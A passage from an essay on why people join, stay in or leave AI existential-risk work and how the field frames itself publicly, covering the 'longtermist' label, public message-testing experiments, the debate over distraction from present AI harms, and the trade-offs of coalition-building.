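If forecasts of a catastrophe move later, the motive that weakens most is fear for one's own life. Suppose a woman of 35 and her daughter of 5 both expect to live to 85. If a catastrophe came in 10 years, the mother would lose 40 years of life and the daughter 70. If it came in 40 years, the mother would lose 10 years and the daughter 40. The later date reduces the mother's selfish reason to prevent it by three quarters, but her reason as a parent by less than half. MacAskill expected people who had joined because of a near-term risk to leave if that risk fell. This seems likely, though parents might be slower to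 go. A longtermist might be encouraged by the later forecast, because research that takes 20 years would now have time to succeed.

An outside job offer can draw someone away from AI risk work without changing her beliefs, and people who care equally about everyone now alive are surprisingly vulnerable to such offers. In the example of 5,000 people who together lower the risk of extinction from 10% to 9.9% over 30 years, each saves about 53 lives a year in expectation. At $4,500 a life, one of them could save as many by giving about $240,000 a year to malaria charities. If a company offers her more than that on top of her present salary, she could take the job, donate the difference and do more good by her own standards, provided her new work didn't increase the risk, as work on a capabilities team might well do. She may also find the money harder to give away once she has it.

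Curious researchers are probably more likely to leave for better problems than for more money. The biologists in Stern's study seemed willing to accept lower pay for more freedom to do science, but a capabilities team may offer both higher pay and the chance to work on the largest models. Two of the three MATS alumni who reported doing capabilities work were in pretraining, which requires many of the same skills as safety research and can be just as absorbing. An employer who wants to keep such people should focus more on giving them access to good models and time to study them than on matching every salary.

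An ambitious researcher has reason to leave a method when it stops producing papers, and to stay while it still produces them, even if they help nobody, because she is still being rewarded. Someone who wants to prevent a catastrophe should instead persist with useful work that journals reject and drop useless work that they accept, although after several years she may be reluctant to admit that it is useless. Nanda's team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority while they were still popular, which is easier to explain by concern about consequences than by ambition.

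A researcher who loses hope and decides catastrophe is almost certain may still think she can reduce its probability from 95% to 94.9%, which saves as many lives in expectation as reducing it from 10% to 9.9%. If she cares about expected deaths, she has no less reason to work than before. But few people can calmly act on this reasoning for years. Someone who fears mainly for her family might reasonably resign to spend time with them, as Lifland's argument about self-interest suggests.

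Duty may be more durable, since it doesn't require much expectation of success. In 2023, Bengio said that he felt "lost" but that "you have to keep going" (Fortune, 2023). Three years later he was still working on AI risk, and wrote that he had never been more confident of a way to keep AI under human control. In *Introducing LawZero*, he attributes his motivation to love of his own and other people's children, and says that fear for himself is not what really moves him. This is one man's account of himself, and his unusual influence gave him a far better chance of making a difference than most people who lose hope.

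Hopelessness can also keep people in their jobs. Coxon's colleagues who saw the race as inevitable had concluded that they could at best make their own part of it as safe as possible. If they had believed that governments or the companies could stop the race, they would have had more reason to leave and campaign for that. A manager who wants to retain safety staff might therefore benefit from their pessimism about politics, as long as the staff still have some hope for their own research.

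Most people have several motives, which should make them less likely to leave. Ines, in her fourth year, stays on the team for her puzzle, her pay and her baby's future, and few events would remove all three. If someone has two motives, each with an independent 30% chance of failing within five years, and leaves only when both have failed, the chance that she leaves in that time is 9%. But this calculation assumes that a motive can only be a reason to stay. Ines's wish for good pay may keep her on a safety team this year and lead her to join a capabilities team next year, when she gets a better offer.

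## How the field describes itself to outsiders

People with their own reasons to work on AI risk may never apply for an AI safety job if a team's name or a campaign's first line suggests that the work is for people with a different philosophy. Names also affect whether voters, donors and officials see the danger as their own concern or as a small movement's preoccupation.

### The word "longtermist"

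In his newsletter Slow Boring, the journalist Matthew Yglesias argued that "longtermist" is a confusing name for people who worry about AI, because they were predicting a significant chance of human extinction within 20 to 40 years (*What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, 2022). This forecast was very controversial, but anyone who believed it would readily agree that we should try to prevent extinction, whether she cared most about her town, the arts or just her family. Yglesias compared the situation to discovering a malaria parasite that was very likely to wipe out humanity within present lifetimes. The discoverer would need to convince people that the parasite was real, but they wouldn't need to share the outlook that had led her to study malaria.

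Yglesias blamed the confusion partly on history. Effective altruism began by challenging people's values, asking them to give to strangers in Burundi rather than to the aquarium in Baltimore, and few people disputed the facts. The argument about AI is mainly about facts, but many people, including Yglesias, kept presenting it as an argument about values.

Yglesias is right that the word "longtermism" hides how soon these people expect a disaster, but it does describe why some of them consider extinction far worse than a disaster with survivors. He also replied to Lifland's comparison of AI with other causes, calling such rankings "a little bit fake" because most people soon run out of useful things to do about AI. He writes five columns a week and would bore his readers if they were all about AI, so he also writes about pandemics and gives 10% of his subscription revenue to a GiveWell fund.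 This is a good answer for a columnist or a donor, who can divide their efforts, but an engineer choosing between full-time jobs in two causes still has to rank them.

In *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist* (2024), Seth Herd argued that most people barely care about possibilities even 20 years away, so arguments about AI should focus on the near future. He had noticed that people who first said AI would not kill anyone often meant that they did not expect human-level AI in their lifetimes. He advised discussing timing first, and politely pointing out that many experts expect human-level AI soon while others do not. If he is right, dropping the word "longtermist" would have achieved little in 2022, when the forecast Yglesias cited was for transformative AI in about 2040.

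Herd relied mostly on his own conversations and on how political and economic institutions behave. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* reports five studies of 2,147 people in the United States and China. They considered preventing extinction a priority for society and wanted far more resources for it. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%. But respondents give up nothing by supporting more spending in a survey, so they may sincerely hold this opinion and never act on it.

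Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor, defended talk of the long term in a reply to Scott Alexander. He agreed that warning of danger is a better way to get the attention of most people outside effective altruism. But people who already accept the danger can become burnt out or fatalistic, and he thought hopeful visions of the future would help keep them motivated. He also suspected that many members of the public would respond better to hope than to alarm. For example, a devout Christian who expects eternity in heaven may not find extinction very frightening, but she might like the idea that a long future would bring many more souls there. Miller warned that the vision has to be familiar, because many religious and conservative people would see nothing worth saving in a future of machines spreading across the galaxy.

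Miller called this a hunch and wanted someone to test it. A hopeful message also doesn't have to be longtermist, since a campaigner can promise a cure for dementia within 15 years. In the discussion of Herd's post, one reader argued that people ignore the distant future mainly because they can't see how their choices affect it, and that vivid descriptions would help. Herd agreed, but when he told people they might no longer have to work, they worried about how to fill their time.

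### New names for teams and people

In a recruitment notice in autumn 2023, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder, described its Global Catastrophic Risks team as "formerly known as the Longtermism team". The team worked on AI and biosecurity, and its stated aim was to make events that cause major harm worldwide less likely. Someone who cares only about people now alive could fully support that aim. But in the same notice, Open Philanthropy still asked applicants for AI governance jobs to be broadly sympathetic to the premises of several essays about AI, including Karnofsky's series on why this may be the most important century.

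Some evidence favoured the new name. In his reply to Alexander, MacAskill reported that when Rethink Priorities tested several terms for such dangers, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did noticeably better than "existential risk". He also thought messages about longtermism had been received about as well as messages about existential risk. A reader objected that the most successful messages mainly emphasised risk, and could not find the results on Rethink Priorities' website.

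Individuals have changed their labels too. Many people who used to call themselves effective altruists now say only that they work on AI safety, and 80,000 Hours, which used to compare many kinds of career, now concentrates on AI. In an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one member of the movement complained that this abandons the habit of asking what matters most. The essayist had met people who had finished a popular introductory AI course and seemed unaware that anyone worried about extinction. Organisations that play down their main purpose to win allies may eventually forget it, like a politician who keeps compromising to have more power later. A reader added that people hired for their government contacts may gradually change an organisation's priorities, and that it may lose the staff who worry most about extinction.

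The essayist wanted people in AI safety to think regularly about factory farming and about mothers whose children die of malaria, and to explain why their own projects matter more. This is not a defence of longtermism in particular, since someone who counts only people now alive could do the same exercise. She might find it uncomfortable, given how uncertain Lifland's estimates are.

The main argument for the change is that people can work together on AI without agreeing on a whole philosophy. The essayist accepted that the old label makes alliances harder and that nobody should have to mention it. The new label may also be more candid, since groups that taught effective altruism had often judged their success by how many students went into AI. Donors have not abandoned other causes. One forum member pointed out that Coefficient Giving had added $175 million to its existing $100 million for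 GiveWell in 2026. The change also removes a test of belief for recruits who are not longtermists, which had little to do with the job.

Outsiders may not have noticed the difference. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) groups the movement and its neighbours as the "EA formation" and treats AI safety as their project. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Torres (2026) also objects to the newer name, because everyone wants technology to be safe and so outsiders misunderstand what the field is about. The essayist made a similar complaint from the other side, that "AI safety" can mean anything from preventing petty scams to preventing extinction. People with different motives can join a field with a vague name, but they may not discover their disagreements until they have to agree on a policy.

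### Tests of public messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children, which also appealed to people without children. Messages about existential risk did worst, ranking last or second to last in most demographic groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

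Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth and ignore dangers they cannot relate to their own lives. The experiment did not test these explanations. It also forced respondents to rank the messages, so the message that came last could still be fairly persuasive. People may also find a message compelling without acting on it. In focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but often thought it was up to them to retrain, and rarely saw the danger as a reason for political action.

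Trippenbach and colleagues also say that people already in AI safety responded to warnings of mortal danger, and that this probably makes them unusual. A message that fails with the public might therefore still be a good way to find researchers.

A British trial came closer to measuring action. *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes an experiment by Social Change Lab, which studies social movements. The Lab had 3,467 British adults read about various harms from AI and measured how willing they were to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, job losses scored 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The index seems to be relative, so the 14 does not mean that 14% of people were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the post does not break down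 the signatures by harm. The American test had no environmental messages, which may be why jobs came first there.

The post also cites the Seismic Foundation for the finding that public concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and Scala, who both work for that foundation, put concern at around 60% and describe it as steady. Campaigners should probably not base a strategy on either trend until someone explains the difference.

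Neither experiment compared appeals to the reader's family, to everyone now alive and to future generations. The American messages about children succeeded, but focus groups discussing that theme repeatedly brought up teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The messages' success therefore does not show that parents would respond to a warning that AI might one day kill everyone, including their children. A better test would describe the same extinction risk to every participant and vary only whose loss the message mentions.

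Talk of extinction may reach politicians more easily than the public. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, recalls that some people advised the campaign group ControlAI to focus on current issues instead of extinction. ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and 112 of them supported its campaign on extinction risk, superintelligence and binding regulation. There was no comparison group, and supporting a campaign carries much less political risk for a lawmaker than voting for an unpopular law. But a briefing, unlike a one-line message, gives people time to ask questions.

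### People moved by harms that AI already causes

Many people want to change AI because of harm it has already done. A woman whose face appears in a deepfake pornographic video can conclude that AI companies should be more careful without predicting what AI will do in the future. Campaigning against such videos is not in itself work to prevent a catastrophe, but one law can serve both purposes, for instance by requiring companies to let outsiders inspect their models.

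Some of these people see the fear of extinction as a rival for attention. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this worry in three online experiments with 10,800 people, mostly Americans. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, some read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Their effects on how people saw immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, were less consistent:

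| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Their likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Their impact if they happen (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

After correction for the number of tests, only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant, and it goes against the idea of distraction. The fall of 0.42 narrowly missed significance and did not replicate in the larger third study. Respondents also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that a few headlines do not distract individual readers, though they cannot show what years of such headlines would do.

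Talk of extinction might still distract institutions, since a grant spent on one problem can't be spent on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts Hoes and Gilardi's result but treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) is more sceptical of the complaint. One version is that talk of extinction increased hype and investment, but ChatGPT could have attracted the investment by itself, and the rapid development that followed could have made more people fear extinction.

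AI researchers seldom name existential risk as their greatest worry. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analyses a 2024 survey of 4,260 people who had published AI papers. When asked for the one thing that worried them most, 3% named existential risk, 4% alignment and control, 7% jobs, 9% misinformation and 11% malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks. But the question doesn't measure how many researchers have existential risk as a lesser worry. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% might still name misinformation because she sees it every day, so the result is compatible with the widespread concern that Grace and colleagues found.

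Experts don't divide neatly into those worried about the present and those worried about catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts were asked to choose the three areas of risk that concerned them most for 2025–2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by centralisation of power with 24% and disinformation with 22%.

The people who study these problems do seem to work in separate groups. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* used keywords to classify 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 as safety, ethics or a mixture, and 9.5% were mixed. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. When a safety author was paired with an ethics author, a chain of up to five co-author links connected them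 in 16.9% of cases, compared with 21.5% when the labels were shuffled at random.

Roytburg and Miller also call the links between the two groups fragile, because the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88% of the shortest paths between them. But the figure was 86% when the labels were shuffled, so most of this concentration probably comes from general co-authorship patterns. Half of the authors with two or more papers had used both kinds of keyword. The gap in collaboration is real, but it may have little to do with motives. A security engineer with no opinion about extinction could count as a safety author, and two people can learn from each other's papers without writing one together.

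Roytburg and Miller suggest that AI safety and AI ethics researchers should share methods. For example, interpretability tools could help ethics researchers find out why a model treats job applicants unfairly, and ethics researchers' experience of consulting the people a system affects could help safety researchers decide what the system should value. Someone who took up interpretability out of curiosity could work on either safety or ethics.

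### What a broader coalition gains and loses

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026) argues that the field cannot get the laws it wants without many more ordinary people. Between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white, attended a San Francisco protest against the AI race that March. Meanwhile, a political fund backed by AI executives and investors had reported raising more than $75 million. Alex McCoy, who organises on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, said the field would never match the industry's money and influence unless it joined forces with other groups. He thinks jobs, surveillance, children and data centres are the issues that will bring hundreds of people to a protest.

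*extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that local campaigns against data centres stalled more than $156 billion of planned construction in 2025. By contrast, *ai safety needs a different kind of movement* criticises major AI safety organisations because almost none of them has tried to build a coalition.

A coalition might also make the field more trustworthy. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, has said that outsiders can't easily judge whether to believe the field's stated motives, when acting on them often leads to the same results as seeking power. *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) argues that effective altruists are too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that "humanists" should lead instead. People attached to humanity, in Scheffler's sense, might trust such leaders more.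 But new leaders will not end the suspicion. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes online accounts that accuse people who warn about AI of promoting left-wing or globalist agendas, and finds that industry insiders and political groups are helping to spread the charge.

The political commentator Anton Leicht argues against building a popular movement in his essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. He told Transformer that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns may drop extinction, which should be central. He also thinks the field's main strengths are its credibility with experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could damage both.

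Recent events partly support Leicht. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* reports that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on data centres, and that the rise of AI populism was not working out quite as safety advocates had hoped. Residents who object to the noise and electricity bills might be satisfied if a company built its data centre elsewhere, but that would not satisfy someone who fears what the company will train there.

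The danger is greatest when opponents can offer part of what the coalition wants. Suppose 100,000 people support a bill to protect children from chatbots, compensate workers whom AI replaces, and let inspectors stop a company from training a dangerous model. If 90,000 of them joined for the children or the workers, and the companies offer to accept those measures if the inspectors are dropped, the coalition's leaders will find the offer hard to refuse. If they accept, the other 10,000 will have worked for a law that does little to prevent extinction, and politicians may feel that they have dealt with AI. But those 10,000 would probably not have got their inspectors by campaigning alone.

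John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, says that extinction is his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". This approach works only if some of the parents and workers who join him come to share his concern, or if their own demands happen to reduce the risk. He should also tell them that he hopes to prevent extinction, for the same reason that a recruiter should be open with a student.

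The safest demands for such a coalition are ones that every member wants for her own reasons. The same forum post reports that 89% of British people want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers. A parent could want one out of concern about chatbots, a nurse out of concern about her job, and a longtermist out of concern about extinction. None of them would have to make the extreme sacrifices that Shulman and Thornley think voters would reject. They would still disagree about what the regulator should examine first. If most voters worry about jobs and children, the regulator may do little to test whether companies can control their most advanced models.
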